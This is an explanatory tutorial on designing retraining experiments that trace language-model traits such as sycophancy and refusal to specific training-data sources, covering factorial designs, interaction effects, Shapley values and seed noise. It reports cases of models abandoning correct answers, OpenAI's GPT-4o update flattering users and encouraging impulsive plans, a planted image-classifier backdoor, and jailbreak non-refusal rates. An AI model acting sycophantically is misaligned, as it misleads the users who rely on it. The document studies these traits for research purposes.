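# Designing retraining experiments that trace a model's traits to its training data sources

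## The problem and a worked example

A retraining experiment tests which parts of a language model's training data give the model a particular habit. The experimenter trains the model several times on altered versions of the data, measures the habit after each training, and compares the results. A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts an enormous body of writing well. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT are language models with further training on conversations. Developers intend some of these assistants' habits, such as declining to help build a bomb, but not others, such as agreeing too readily with the user.

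Retraining experiments follow the same logic as field trials of fertilizers, and statisticians worked out much of the theory for farms and factories long before language models existed. The difficulty with language models is that each trial is expensive. Nobody can afford to train on every version of the data, so the experimenter has to choose a few versions that together provide as much information as possible.

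### Stages, sources and mixtures

Developers train an assistant in stages, each with its own data. In pretraining, by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in varied text, mostly from the web. Mid-training continues this with a smaller, better selection of text, usually rich in mathematics, code and worked questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model on prompts paired with good answers, which turns it from a text predictor into a model that answers questions. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and shifts the model toward the better one. Many developers finish with reinforcement learning, where the model writes answers, a program or a second model grades them, and training makes highly graded answers more likely.

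Few developers publish the data behind these stages. The Allen Institute for AI does so for its Olmo models, so research on the origin of traits relies heavily on them. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining text and 100 billion of mid-training text. The SFT data for the Instruct version, which is meant for ordinary chat, contain about 2.15 million prompts from 22 named collections. WildChat, a record of real conversations between users and chatbots, supplies 302,406 of them, and the multilingual collection Aya supplies 99,987. Three safety collections (CoCoNot, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak) together supply about 110,000, or 5 percent of the total.

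Each of these collections is a *source*, a named part of the training data that an experimenter can include, leave out or reweight as a unit. The experimenter decides where one source ends and the next begins. Ettinger and colleagues list their three safety collections separately but treated them as one block when they tested how each kind of data affected the model. A *mixture* is the set of sources used in training and the share of each. In a *run*, the experimenter trains the model once on one version of the data, then measures the model's traits. Every run has a *seed*, the number that fixes its random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. Two runs that differ only in their seed produce somewhat different models.

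### Traits and how to score them

A *trait* is a tendency that a model shows across many prompts, and experimenters measure it as a rate or a score. Sycophancy is the trait that researchers have studied most in work on tracing traits to training data. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the tendency to change a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one. The suggestion can come before the question ("I think the answer is B") or as an objection after the model has answered. In both cases, experimenters usually take the questions that the model gets right on its own and report the percentage on which it abandons the right answer under pressure.

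Other tests go by the same name and measure something else. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, applied three published tests to open models at successive stages of training. The first counts right answers that the model drops when a user disputes them, on mathematical and medical questions. In the second, users describe themselves and their beliefs before asking for the model's view, and the score is the share of replies that side with the user. The third grades replies to personal dilemmas for flattery, evasiveness and uncritical acceptance of the user's account. For the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 the results, in percent, were these:

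| Test | Base model | After SFT | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a right answer when disputed | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Sides with the user's opinion | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Flatters or evades in personal advice | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |

The first score fell by 18 points between the base model and the end of fine-tuning, while the third rose by 31. A single source could likewise push two of these scores in opposite directions, so an experimenter who wants to know which source causes sycophancy must choose a test before the first run. Comparing stages can show that a score moved during fine-tuning, but not which of the more than twenty fine-tuning sources moved it.

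Yao and colleagues warn that the sycophancy rate mixes two quantities, the weight a model gives the user's suggestion and its confidence in its own answer. The model changes its answer when the first outweighs the second. A data source that only made the model more confident would therefore lower the sycophancy rate, even though the model gave the user's opinion as much weight as before.

Refusal, the tendency to decline a request, is easier to recognize in a model's answers, but how much of it is desirable depends on the request. Rosser and Lee scored refusal and six other habits of a small fine-tuned Olmo 3 model in a 2026 Alignment Forum post. They wrote 100 questions and a rubric for each habit, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers.

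### Why a suspect in the data is only a suspect

Knowing the source of a trait lets a developer repair the training data rather than only patch the finished model. In an unusually clear case, OpenAI's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, more with each generation. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reinforcement learning reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5's training had begun before the diagnosis, so for that model OpenAI relied on an instruction in the prompt instead.

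An earlier case has a less tidy cause. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. The early assessment in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone and may have tipped the model over in combination. One of them was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If that assessment is right, a search for the single guilty change would have come back empty. (Both cases involve rewards, not collections of text, but a reward is also a part of training that developers can switch on and off.)

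Reading the training data can fail to reveal where a trait comes from, even when the trait is easy to spot in the text. Rosser and Lee studied a model's habit of using bold type, which appears in training answers as a pair of asterisks on either side of the bolded words. They deleted every double asterisk from the fine-tuning data and retrained, but the share of answers with bold type did not fall. Their best guess is that the mid-trained model already had the habit and that fine-tuning on almost any assistant-like text would bring it out.

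Researchers also have more systematic ways to rank training examples, none of which requires retraining the model. *Under the Influence* (2026) defines influence functions as estimates of how a model's predictions would change if developers retrained it without a given example. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to recognize a trait from the model's activations, the internal values the model computes as it processes text. The probe can then score every training example. A model acting as judge reads each example and uses a written rubric to grade how likely the example is to foster the trait.

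All of these methods produce guesses about what the model would have been like without the data. Influence functions come closest to addressing that question. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) presents them as a substitute for leaving out one example and retraining, which is usually infeasible. But they calculate the effect of an infinitesimal change in one example's weight, and deleting a source of 50,000 examples is a far larger change. A probe or a judge measures only resemblance. Yang and colleagues ranked whole datasets by how strongly they activated a "sycophancy direction" inside the model, and they state that such a ranking does not establish cause.

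An example can also score highly because of some other feature that happens to occur alongside the one of interest, as *Under the Influence* points out. And if two sources each suffice to produce a trait, both may score highly, yet removing only one leaves the trait in place. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched the real effects of changing the data. *Under the Influence* uses a direct check, training one model with the suspect data and another without it. This check also has some error because training is partly random, a weakness that *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes in retraining results generally.

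### Counting the versions

*Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) provides a convenient notation for this problem. It treats the outcome of training as a function of the subset of data used, and writes that subset as a string of zeros and ones, with a 1 for each item present. The items in the paper were single images in a training set for image classifiers, but the same notation works when the items are sources. With three sources, 101 means that the first and third are included and the second is not.

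Each additional source doubles the number of on/off versions, so *k* sources give 2^*k* versions. Eight sources give 256, twenty give 1,048,576, and the 22 sources in Olmo 3's chat fine-tuning give more than four million. Varying the *share* of each source as well would make the number of versions unlimited.

When Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned their 32-billion-weight Think model, each candidate used 256 GPUs, the processors that do the training, for 36 hours. At the team's figure of $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to about $18,400. All 256 versions of an eight-source mixture would cost $4.7 million at that rate, compared with the $2.75 million they estimate for training the whole model once, from pretraining to the end. Twenty sources would cost about $19 billion. Smaller models cost much less per run, and the team developed its recipe on models of 7 billion weights or fewer, but each added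 source still doubles the number of runs. Even small checks can take a lot of computing time. The retraining that tested the attributions in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, took about 5,700 GPU-hours.

Developers deal with this by testing a few versions. For the chat model, Ettinger and colleagues began with a base mixture of 100,000 examples and added one category at a time, such as mathematics, safety or science, for nine mixtures in all. This is a sensible way to see whether a category is worth including, but it cannot show how two categories interact, and an interaction seems to have caused the problem in the GPT-4o case.

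### Eight sources and sixteen runs

An invented example makes it possible to compare designs against a known truth. The numbers in it come from no real model. Eight fine-tuning sources, A to H, can each be on or off. Write *a* = 1 if source A is on and *a* = 0 if it is off, and likewise for the others. The true scores, in percentage points, are

sycophancy = 20 + 8*a* + 8*bd*

refusal = 5 + 20(*f* + *g* − *fg*)

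Sycophancy starts at 20 points. Source A adds 8 regardless of which other sources are on, and B and D add another 8 only if both are on. Refusal starts at 5 points and rises by 20 if F or G or both are on. F and G might be two safety collections that teach the same lesson, so adding the second has no further effect. Sources C, E and H affect neither trait. With all sources on, sycophancy is 36 and refusal is 25.

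The experimenter knows none of this and sees only the scores of finished runs. The noise in each trait's score has a standard deviation of 4 points, half the size of A's effect. The experimenter can do only 16 of the 256 possible runs. Each run yields both scores, so the second trait needs no extra training.

Two quantities summarize what a source does. *Design of Experiments for Screening* (Woods and Lewis, 2015), a review of methods for finding the few inputs that matter among many, gives the standard definitions of both. The *main effect* of a source is the average true score over all versions that include it minus the average over all versions that do not. For A, this compares 128 versions with the other 128. Sycophancy averages 30 with A and 22 without, so the main effect is 8, as the formula suggests.

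For the other active sources, the averages don't show how the score varies across the states of a pair. The table gives the true score for each state of a pair, averaged over all settings of the remaining six sources.

| State of the pair | Sycophancy, by B and D | Refusal, by F and G |
|---|---|---|
| Neither on | 24 | 5 |
| Only the first on | 24 | 25 |
| Only the second on | 24 | 25 |
| Both on | 32 | 25 |

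With B on, sycophancy averages (24 + 32)/2 = 28; with B off it averages 24. The main effect of B is 4, and by symmetry so is that of D. Yet there is no version of the data in which switching B on adds 4 points. It adds 8 if D is present and nothing if D is absent. In the same way F has a main effect on refusal of 25 − 15 = 10, as does G, although F really adds either 20 or nothing. (The main effect is not the only reasonable summary. The leave-one-out effect, the drop in the score when the experimenter takes one source out of the full mixture, is 8 for B and 0 for F. Shapley values, which average a source's contribution over every order of adding the sources, equal the main effects here, because no interaction in the example involves more than two sources.)

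The *interaction* of two sources, which the main effects don't measure, is half the difference between the effect of one source when the other is on and its effect when the other is off. For B and D that is (8 − 0)/2 = 4. For F and G it is (0 − 20)/2 = −10. A positive interaction means that the two sources together do more than the sum of their separate effects, and a negative one means that they overlap. Some textbooks leave out the half and would report 8 and −20, so published figures are directly comparable only if they use the same convention.

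The half is there to put interactions on the same footing as main effects in a regression. Code each source as *x* = +1 when it is on and *x* = −1 when it is off, and the two formulas become

sycophancy = 26 + 4*x*_A + 2*x*_B + 2*x*_D + 2*x*_B*x*_D

refusal = 20 + 5*x*_F + 5*x*_G − 5*x*_F*x*_G

The constant is the average over all 256 versions. Every main effect and interaction is twice its coefficient, because going from off to on is a step of two units.

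A complete description of eight on/off sources includes 255 such effects for each trait: 8 main effects, 28 interactions between pairs, and 219 among three or more sources. In the example, only four of them are nonzero for sycophancy and three for refusal, but the experimenter does not know which. Sixteen runs give sixteen noisy numbers per trait, too few to estimate 255 effects and an average. With any design that fits the budget, the experimenter has to assume that most of the effects are zero or negligible. Designs differ in which of these assumptions can be wrong without invalidating the results.

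## Which effect is being estimated

"The effect of source B" can mean several things, and in the worked example the estimate ranges from 0 to 8 points depending on the meaning. Before choosing a design, the experimenter has to decide what the model trains on when B is left out and which other sources are included. Different choices require different runs, so it is often too late to change the question once the runs are finished.

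### What the model trains on instead

Suppose the eight sources contribute 50,000 examples each, 400,000 in all, and the experimenter switches off source A. *Dropping* A leaves 350,000 examples and shortens training by an eighth. *Replacing* A puts 50,000 neutral examples in its place. *Rescaling* draws more from the other seven sources to bring the total back to 400,000. Each then contributes about 57,000 examples, including repeats if it has too few unused ones.

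Dropping a source is simple, but it changes the amount of training as well as its content. If any 50,000 examples made the model 1 point more sycophantic, sources C, E and H would each seem to have an effect of 1 point. No regression on the finished runs can remove this error. The number of examples in a run is the sum of the sizes of its sources, so an effect proportional to that total can't be distinguished from a small effect of every source.

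Isonuma and Titov (2024), in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, studied how much each of eight pretraining datasets contributed to toxic, biased and untruthful output from a small model. They found that simply dropping a dataset overstated the influence of the large ones, so they trained every comparison model for the same number of steps on the remaining data, which is a form of rescaling. They argue that people who ask about a dataset's influence usually care more about the type of data in it than the quantity.

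When A is removed, rescaling raises the share of every other source by a seventh, so a change in the score could come from the added G as easily as from the absence of A. This is a minor worry with one source off, but with four off each remaining source's share doubles, and with seven off the last one's share grows eightfold. The share of a source that is "on" therefore depends on how many others are off, which is a reason to consider designs that vary the shares directly.

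The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes another way to keep the total fixed, which the developers used to choose mid-training data. In each small test run, half the data came from the previous large run's mixture and half from the new source under test. Every new source replaces the same data, so the sources can be compared with one another. But the measured effect is that of the source at a 50 percent share minus that of the data it replaced. A small dataset that makes up 2 percent of the final mixture may have a much smaller effect, or a different one.

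Replacement avoids these problems if the replacement text is neutral for the trait, but reading the text is an unreliable way to check. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 chat model abandons a right answer when the user objects. The rate rose from 12 percent before preference training to 32 percent after it, yet nothing in the preference data looked like the cause. Only 4 percent of the answer pairs came from conversations with more than one turn. The user corrected a fact in just 11 pairs, and none of those showed the assistant giving up a right answer.

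The cause was the choice of models that wrote the answers. In just under half the pairs, a large Qwen3 model wrote the preferred answer and a very small one wrote the rejected answer, and the large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. Training on these pairs alone gave a rate of 35 percent. When Blank and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected answers, the rate fell to 0.6 percent. An experimenter looking for harmless filler could easily have picked data like this. It is safer to repeat an important comparison with a second, unrelated filler and check whether the effect persists.

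Replacing and rescaling both cost as much as a full run, whereas dropping half the data cuts the cost roughly in half. For Olmo 3's 32-billion-weight Think model, that would reduce the cost of a run from $18,400 to about $9,200. Ilyas and colleagues took advantage of this saving when they trained 300,000 image classifiers on random halves of a training set, 750,000 on random fifths and 1.5 million on random tenths. Each of these three groups processed as much data as 150,000 full trainings. Removing one source at a time saves only about an eighth of the cost, since seven-eighths of the data stay in.

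Whether to save compute by dropping a source without replacing it depends on whether the quantity of training data alone affects the trait. The experimenter can test this by training on a random half of every source, which halves the total and leaves the proportions unchanged. If the trait score hardly changes, dropping a source is probably safe.

### Which other sources are present

Medical statisticians have the same difficulty with trials that give patients two treatments in all four combinations. *Estimands for factorial trials* (Kahan, Morris and colleagues, 2022) shows that "the effect of treatment A" is undefined until the investigators specify what happens to treatment B. They might want the effect of A when no patients get B, when all patients do, or when doctors prescribe B as they ordinarily would. They might also want the effect of both treatments compared with neither. Kahan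 and colleagues want investigators to choose among these effects before deciding on the analysis.

Most of the possible definitions of a training source's effect, including the usual ones, correspond to different choices of *p*, the probability that each of the other sources is on. In the worked example, B affects sycophancy only when D is on, so its average effect is 8*p*. F affects refusal only when G is off, so its average effect is 20(1 − *p*). The effect of A is 8 whatever *p* is.

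The *leave-one-out effect* has *p* = 1, since all the other sources are included. Setting *p* = 0 gives the effect of adding a source to nothing, or to a fixed base mixture.

A *half-filled average* has *p* = 1/2. This is the main effect from the previous section. A two-level factorial design estimates it because the design includes each source in half of its runs. In game theory, the same quantity is called the Banzhaf value, and *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) proposed it as a measure of training data's value.

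The *average marginal effect* is the general case. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the expected change in a model's behavior when one item is added to a random subset of the others. An item can be a single example or a whole source, such as everything from one website. The experimenter chooses how to draw the subsets, and the inclusion probability *p* can be random, with a new value for each subset. A regression on random subsets estimates this effect for all the items at once.

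The *Shapley value* is the average marginal effect when *p* is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, as Lin and colleagues prove. The average of 8*p* over that range is 4, and the average of 20(1 − *p*) is 10. The effects for the worked example are then:

| | Added alone (*p* = 0) | Half-filled average (*p* = 1/2) | Shapley value (*p* uniform) | Leave-one-out (*p* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
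| A on sycophancy | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| B on sycophancy | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| D on sycophancy | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| *Sum (true total 16)* | 8 | 16 | 16 | 24 |
| F on refusal | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| G on refusal | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| *Sum (true total 20)* | 40 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

Leave-one-out assigns 8 points each to A, B and D, a total of 24, although the three together raise sycophancy by only 16. It counts the joint contribution of B and D twice, because removing either one eliminates it. For refusal, it undercounts instead, assigning F and G zero points each.

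The half-filled average and the Shapley value can differ when three or more sources interact. Suppose three sources add 24 points, but only when all three are on. If each source is on independently with probability *p*, the effect of each is 24*p*², so the half-filled average is 6, the Shapley value is 8 and the leave-one-out effect is 24. Only the Shapley values sum to the true total of 24.

The two averages differ because they weight the subsets differently. With eight sources, there are 128 subsets of the other seven. The half-filled average gives each subset the same weight, so the comparison at the full mixture has a weight of 1/128, while more than half of the total weight goes to subsets of three or four sources. The Shapley value gives equal weight to each *size* of subset, from none of the other sources to all seven, so the same comparison has a weight of 1/8.

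In real data, even the sign of a source's effect can depend on what other data it is combined with. Besides the pairs written by two fixed models, Olmo 3's preference data have a second large part, in which GPT-4.1 picked the better and worse answers from those of 23 models. When Blank and colleagues trained on this part alone, sycophancy rose above its starting level of 12 percent, though by less than half as much as with the full data. But adding this part and a small set of longer conversations to the two-model pairs lowered the rate from 35 percent to 32. The three-point gap may be noise, and the runs also differed in the amount of data. Still, an experimenter who tested the GPT-judged part alone would conclude that it causes sycophancy, while one who removed it from the full recipe would see no drop in sycophancy.

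### Redundant sources

F and G are redundant, meaning either can substitute for the other. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) describes the same failure of leave-one-out for two interchangeable inputs to a single prediction.

Lin and colleagues planted 50 doctored pictures among the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark for image classifiers, to teach a classifier to give a wrong label whenever a small red square appeared. They then trained classifiers on random subsets of all sizes and measured how strongly each one favored the wrong label on a test image with the square. Removing up to half of the training data at random made no difference. The attack began to fail only when somewhere between half and a tenth of the data remained. A random half still contains about 25 of the doctored pictures, which is evidently enough for the attack to work. The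 pictures are so redundant that each has a leave-one-out effect of practically zero, although there would be no attack without the 50.

The same result shows that half-filled designs work well with two redundant sources but not with many. If five safety collections taught the same lesson, refusal would rise by 20 points once any one of them was included, and each would have an average effect of 20(1 − *p*)⁴ points. In a half-filled design that effect would be 1.25 points, while the Shapley value would be 4. This is why Lin and colleagues vary *p* from subset to subset, since they could not know in advance the training set size at which the pictures would begin to matter.

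Adding up separate effects can also overestimate the combined effect. F and G each add 20 points when they are the only source, which suggests a total of 40. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, describe a similar problem: methods that score a group of examples by summing their influence scores ignore interactions between examples, so they overcount near-duplicates.

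If the experimenter suspects that some sources are redundant, the simplest remedy is to treat them as one source. F and G combined have an effect of 20 points by every definition in the table. Ettinger and colleagues combined their safety collections in this way, so they did not learn which collections mattered.

### Consequences and credit

The leave-one-out effect is by definition the right quantity for a developer who wants to know what will happen if one source is cut from the real recipe. The intervention should also match the developer's plan, dropping the source if the developer will train on less data and rescaling the other sources if they will fill the gap.

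The leave-one-out effect is much less useful to a developer who plans several cuts, because the effects of separate cuts don't always add up. Each of the three sources of sycophancy has a leave-one-out effect of 8 points. Cutting A and B lowers the score by 16, but cutting B and D lowers it by only 8, because either cut alone removes everything those two sources contribute together. Adding up the separate effects is more dangerous for refusal. F and G each look dispensable, but a developer who cut both would lose all 20 points.

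If several data suppliers have to share a payment or the blame, their shares should add up to the total. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) restates the classic result that only the Shapley value satisfies four conditions together: an item that changes nothing gets nothing, interchangeable items get equal amounts, values add up across different measures of performance, and the amounts sum to the whole. Wang and Jia note that the last condition is contentious in machine learning. A developer needs only a ranking to find bad data, and Wang and Jia prefer the half-filled average for that purpose because its rankings are less affected by noise.

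A source's credit doesn't predict the effect of removing any particular set of sources, and it depends on which other sources are in the training data. Without G, F would get 20 points instead of 10 for the same text. A supplier could also gain credit by splitting one collection in two. If F's owner offered it as two sources, each enough on its own to teach the lesson, there would be three interchangeable sources with a Shapley value of 6.7 each, and F's owner would get 13.3 points instead of 10.

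The half-filled average seems more useful when the recipe is still undecided. A developer who does not know whether D will be included has little use for an estimate of B's effect that assumes D is included.

### Are half-filled mixtures too unlike the real one?

If the developer will train the deployed model on seven or eight of the eight sources, an average dominated by mixtures of three to five sources mostly describes models that nobody will deploy. It gives effects of 4 for B and 10 for F, but the effects in the developer's recipe are 8 and 0.

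Ignoring interactions between treatments has caused problems in other fields. In *Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments*, Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich (2025) examined 27 factorial experiments from leading economics journals. Nineteen ignored interactions in their analysis, and more than half of their results lost statistical significance once the interactions were included. In medicine, *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials* asks investigators to state whether they want to estimate a treatment's effect with or without the other treatment, because the groups they compare often don't match the effect they want.

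Half-filled runs can still answer the developer's question, but only if the experimenter uses a design that can estimate the interactions, rather than assuming they are zero. Zhao and Ding (2021), in *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments*, treat a main effect as a weighted average of the effects at each setting of the other factor. They show that changing the weights changes the main effect by the shift in weight times the interaction. (They define the interaction without the factor of ½, so it is 8 for B and D and −20 for F and G.) Moving from *p* = 1/2 to *p* = 1 shifts the weight by ½. This gives 4 + ½ × 8 = 8 for B and 10 − ½ × 20 = 0 for F, which are the leave-one-out effects.

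Some evidence also suggests that the conversion may matter less than one would fear. Ilyas and colleagues fitted additive models, with no interactions, to their image classifiers. The models' predictions for new random subsets had a correlation above 0.99 with the actual results, and they remained informative for training sets unlike those used in the fitting. Using these models, the researchers found that for half of the test images, deleting fewer than 200 well-chosen training images (0.4 percent of the data) was enough to make the classifier mislabel the test image.

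A source may make up an eighth of a training set, far more than a single image does, and the effect of a group can differ from the sum of its members' effects. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) constructs simple cases in which the two differ by a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the group. Lin and colleagues' doctored pictures are a practical example of such a difference.

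The experimenter can also compromise by keeping each source on in three-quarters of the runs. The average effect of B is then 6 and that of F is 5, both closer to their values in the full recipe. This leaves fewer runs without each source and, if the experimenter is dropping data, saves less compute. Zhao and Ding recommend a similar adjustment for pilot studies. If a third of the population will eventually receive a second treatment, the effect of the first should be averaged with a weight of one-third on its effect with the second treatment and two-thirds on its effect without it. A developer who is about to cut a particular source should still train the full recipe without it, since that is the model users will get.

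## Noise between runs and how to spend a budget on it

Two models trained on identical data get different trait scores, and one model measured twice can also get two different scores. A 5-point rise in sycophancy after a change to the data may therefore have nothing to do with the change. In the worked example, the noise has a standard deviation of 4 points per run. Whether the experimenter should spend money on prompts, seeds or new versions of the data depends on where that noise comes from.

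### What the noise consists of

A trait score varies for four reasons. The seed changes the model. The prompts are a limited selection from all those the experimenter could have written. The model samples its answers at random, so the same prompt may bring out the trait once and not the next time. And the judge that grades the answers makes mistakes. If these are independent, their variances add up. With *n* prompts and *k* answers to each,

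variance of the score = σ²_seed + σ²_prompt/*n* + (σ²_answer + σ²_judge)/(*nk*)

Here σ²_prompt measures how much the chance of seeing the trait differs between prompts, and σ²_answer measures how much answers to the same prompt differ.

For a yes/no trait with one answer per prompt, the last three variances sum to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the rate. A 30 percent rate on 500 prompts therefore has a measurement variance of 0.3 × 0.7/500 = 0.00042, or a standard deviation of about 2.05 points. If seeds add a standard deviation of 3.5 points, the total standard deviation is √(3.5² + 2.05²) ≈ 4 points.

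More prompts soon stop helping. With 2,000 prompts, the measurement noise halves to 1 point, but the total falls only from 4.1 points to 3.6, and more prompts cannot bring it below 3.5. Averaging over a second seed would lower the total to about 3. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) proves in general that a larger test set reduces the noise from test items but not the variance between seeds, which only further runs can reduce.

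The choice of prompts can also matter more than their number. *Signal and Noise*, a 2025 paper on evaluating language models, found that a set of 1,000 easy science questions was better than MMLU, a general-knowledge test about ten times as large, at predicting which training data would produce the better model.

Whether to collect several answers per prompt depends on whether the trait varies more between answers to the same prompt or between prompts. If every prompt brings out the trait 30 percent of the time, ten answers to each prompt are as good as ten times as many prompts. If 30 percent of the prompts always bring it out and the others never do, extra answers add no information. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that variation between answers to the same prompt was usually larger than variation between prompts.

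The formula covers only the judge's random errors. A judge that catches 90 percent of sycophantic answers and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others would shrink A's effect from 8 points to 6.4, and more data would not correct this. Systematic errors like these can be large. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) measured an average non-refusal rate of 52.8 percent with its judge, then corrected the figure to 27.8 percent after checking a sample of the judge's labels.

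### The same prompts for every run

Experimenters can remove some noise without extra compute by giving every model the same prompts. Some prompts invite flattery from almost any model, and a model that happens to get more of them looks more sycophantic. With shared prompts, this effect cancels when the experimenter subtracts one score from another. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For two models that each solve about half, the standard error of the difference is 6 points on separate sets of problems and 4 points on a shared set. Averaging over many answers to each shared problem lowers it to 1 or 2 points. In the worked example, sharing prompts could reduce the noise in comparisons from 4 points per run to 3.5 at best, because the rest comes from the seeds.

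Other details of the test should also stay fixed. *Not Just RLHF* (2026) reports how often a model gave in to a panel of named peers that supported a wrong answer. On the same 400 questions, the rate was 75.8, 78.0 or 79.5 percent, depending only on which wrong answers the panel supported.

The drawback is that the result then applies to only one set of prompts. If source A makes a model flatter users mainly about their poetry, and half the prompts contain poems, more runs will make the estimate more precise but no more representative.

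### Rates near 0 or 100 percent

No source can lower a 2 percent refusal rate by 5 points, however strongly it pushes the model toward compliance. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing log-odds, or logits, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), instead of rates. On this scale, a rise from 2 to 4 percent counts about as much as a rise from 50 to 67 percent, since both roughly double the odds. The logit of 0 or 100 percent is infinite, so the paper adds one imaginary answer of each kind to the counts before calculating it.

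Converting a rate to a logit doesn't add information, though. At a rate of 2 percent, 500 prompts yield about ten cases, and the logit has a standard error of 0.32, compared with 0.10 at a rate of 30 percent. A graded score can provide more information. The judge might rate flattery from 1 to 10, or the experimenter might record the probability that the model gives to the user's wrong answer, which can change even when the model's final choice does not.

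The scale also affects what counts as an interaction. A adds 8 percentage points of sycophancy whether B and D are on or off, so there is no interaction on that scale. In logits, A adds 0.44 when they are off (from 20 to 28 percent) and 0.37 when they are on (from 28 to 36 percent), which is a small interaction. The experimenter should therefore choose the scale before seeing the results.

### How much traits vary between seeds

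Published measurements suggest that 3.5 points is a realistic figure for seed variation, but the variation differs widely between traits, even within one experiment. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. Accuracy was 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 percent, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The share of answers that lacked the requested final line was 10, 41 and 3 percent. But all three models reasoned in Greek almost without exception, and their typical reasoning was 132, 148 and 152 words long. The length is better evidence of stability, because the language measure was already at its maximum. The 7.7-point range in accuracy exceeded every effect of data or training recipe that the team had measured, and it overturned five conclusions they had already written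 down.

Safety traits vary by similar amounts. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on ordinary instruction data, with five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. In the most extreme case, a model with 1 billion parameters fulfilled 73 percent of harmful requests with one seed and 82 percent with another. Some of that gap may be measurement noise, since repeated tests of a single model also gave different scores. In *SafeEvo* (2026), the rate of compliance with harmful requests varied between training seeds by 2.4 to 7.0 points across three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), two seeds of the same refusal training differed by up to 8 points in how often the model refused harmless requests, but by at most 2.3 points in how often it gave unsafe answers to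 harmful ones.

The stage of training at which the seed varies also matters. Chang and colleagues took models pretrained on 25 data mixtures, with three pretraining seeds per mixture, and gave each the same safety training with two seeds, for a total of 150 models. The data mixture accounted for 49 percent of the variance in how often the models failed to refuse disguised harmful requests, the pretraining run for 32 percent and the safety-training seed for 19 percent. These shares are rough, and the 95 percent interval for the data mixture's share runs from 12 to 70 percent. An experimenter who starts every fine-tuning run from the same base model measures only the variation from the fine-tuning seed, and the results may not hold for another base model. With one model per mixture, the standard error of a mixture's score was 3.44 points, and 23.4 percent of comparisons ranked two mixtures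 in the opposite order from their six-model averages. Three pretraining runs per mixture lowered the standard error to 1.99 points.

Some habits seem to vary much less between runs. Højmark and colleagues trained a model five times, each time on a new sample of synthetic documents about a coding convention. The share of programs that followed the convention ranged from 82 to 88 percent partway through training and from 82 to 86 percent at the end. They scored only 200 to 245 programs per run, so measurement noise alone could explain a range of nearly 6 points. But any two samples shared 81 to 84 percent of their documents, and fully independent samples might have produced a wider spread.

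### How many runs to plan

Kirouane and Petrocheilos use a standard formula for the number of seeds that each of two versions needs:

seeds per version = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ/Δ)²

σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the effect to be detected. The 1.96 allows a 5 percent chance of a false finding, and the 1.28 gives a 90 percent chance of detecting a real effect. Their largest accuracy effect, 6.3 points, would have needed about 11 seeds per version, and an effect of 3.2 points would have needed about 40. They could afford neither.

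In the worked example, detecting A's 8-point effect this way takes six runs with A and six without, which uses 12 of the 16 runs on a single source. A design that varies all the sources at once uses every run to estimate the effect of every source.

The formula is only as accurate as the estimate of σ, and a few seeds give a poor estimate. The 95 percent interval for the estimate of 4.4 points runs from 2.3 to 27.7. For the 6.3-point effect, the formula gives 3 seeds per version at the lower limit and about 400 at the upper limit.

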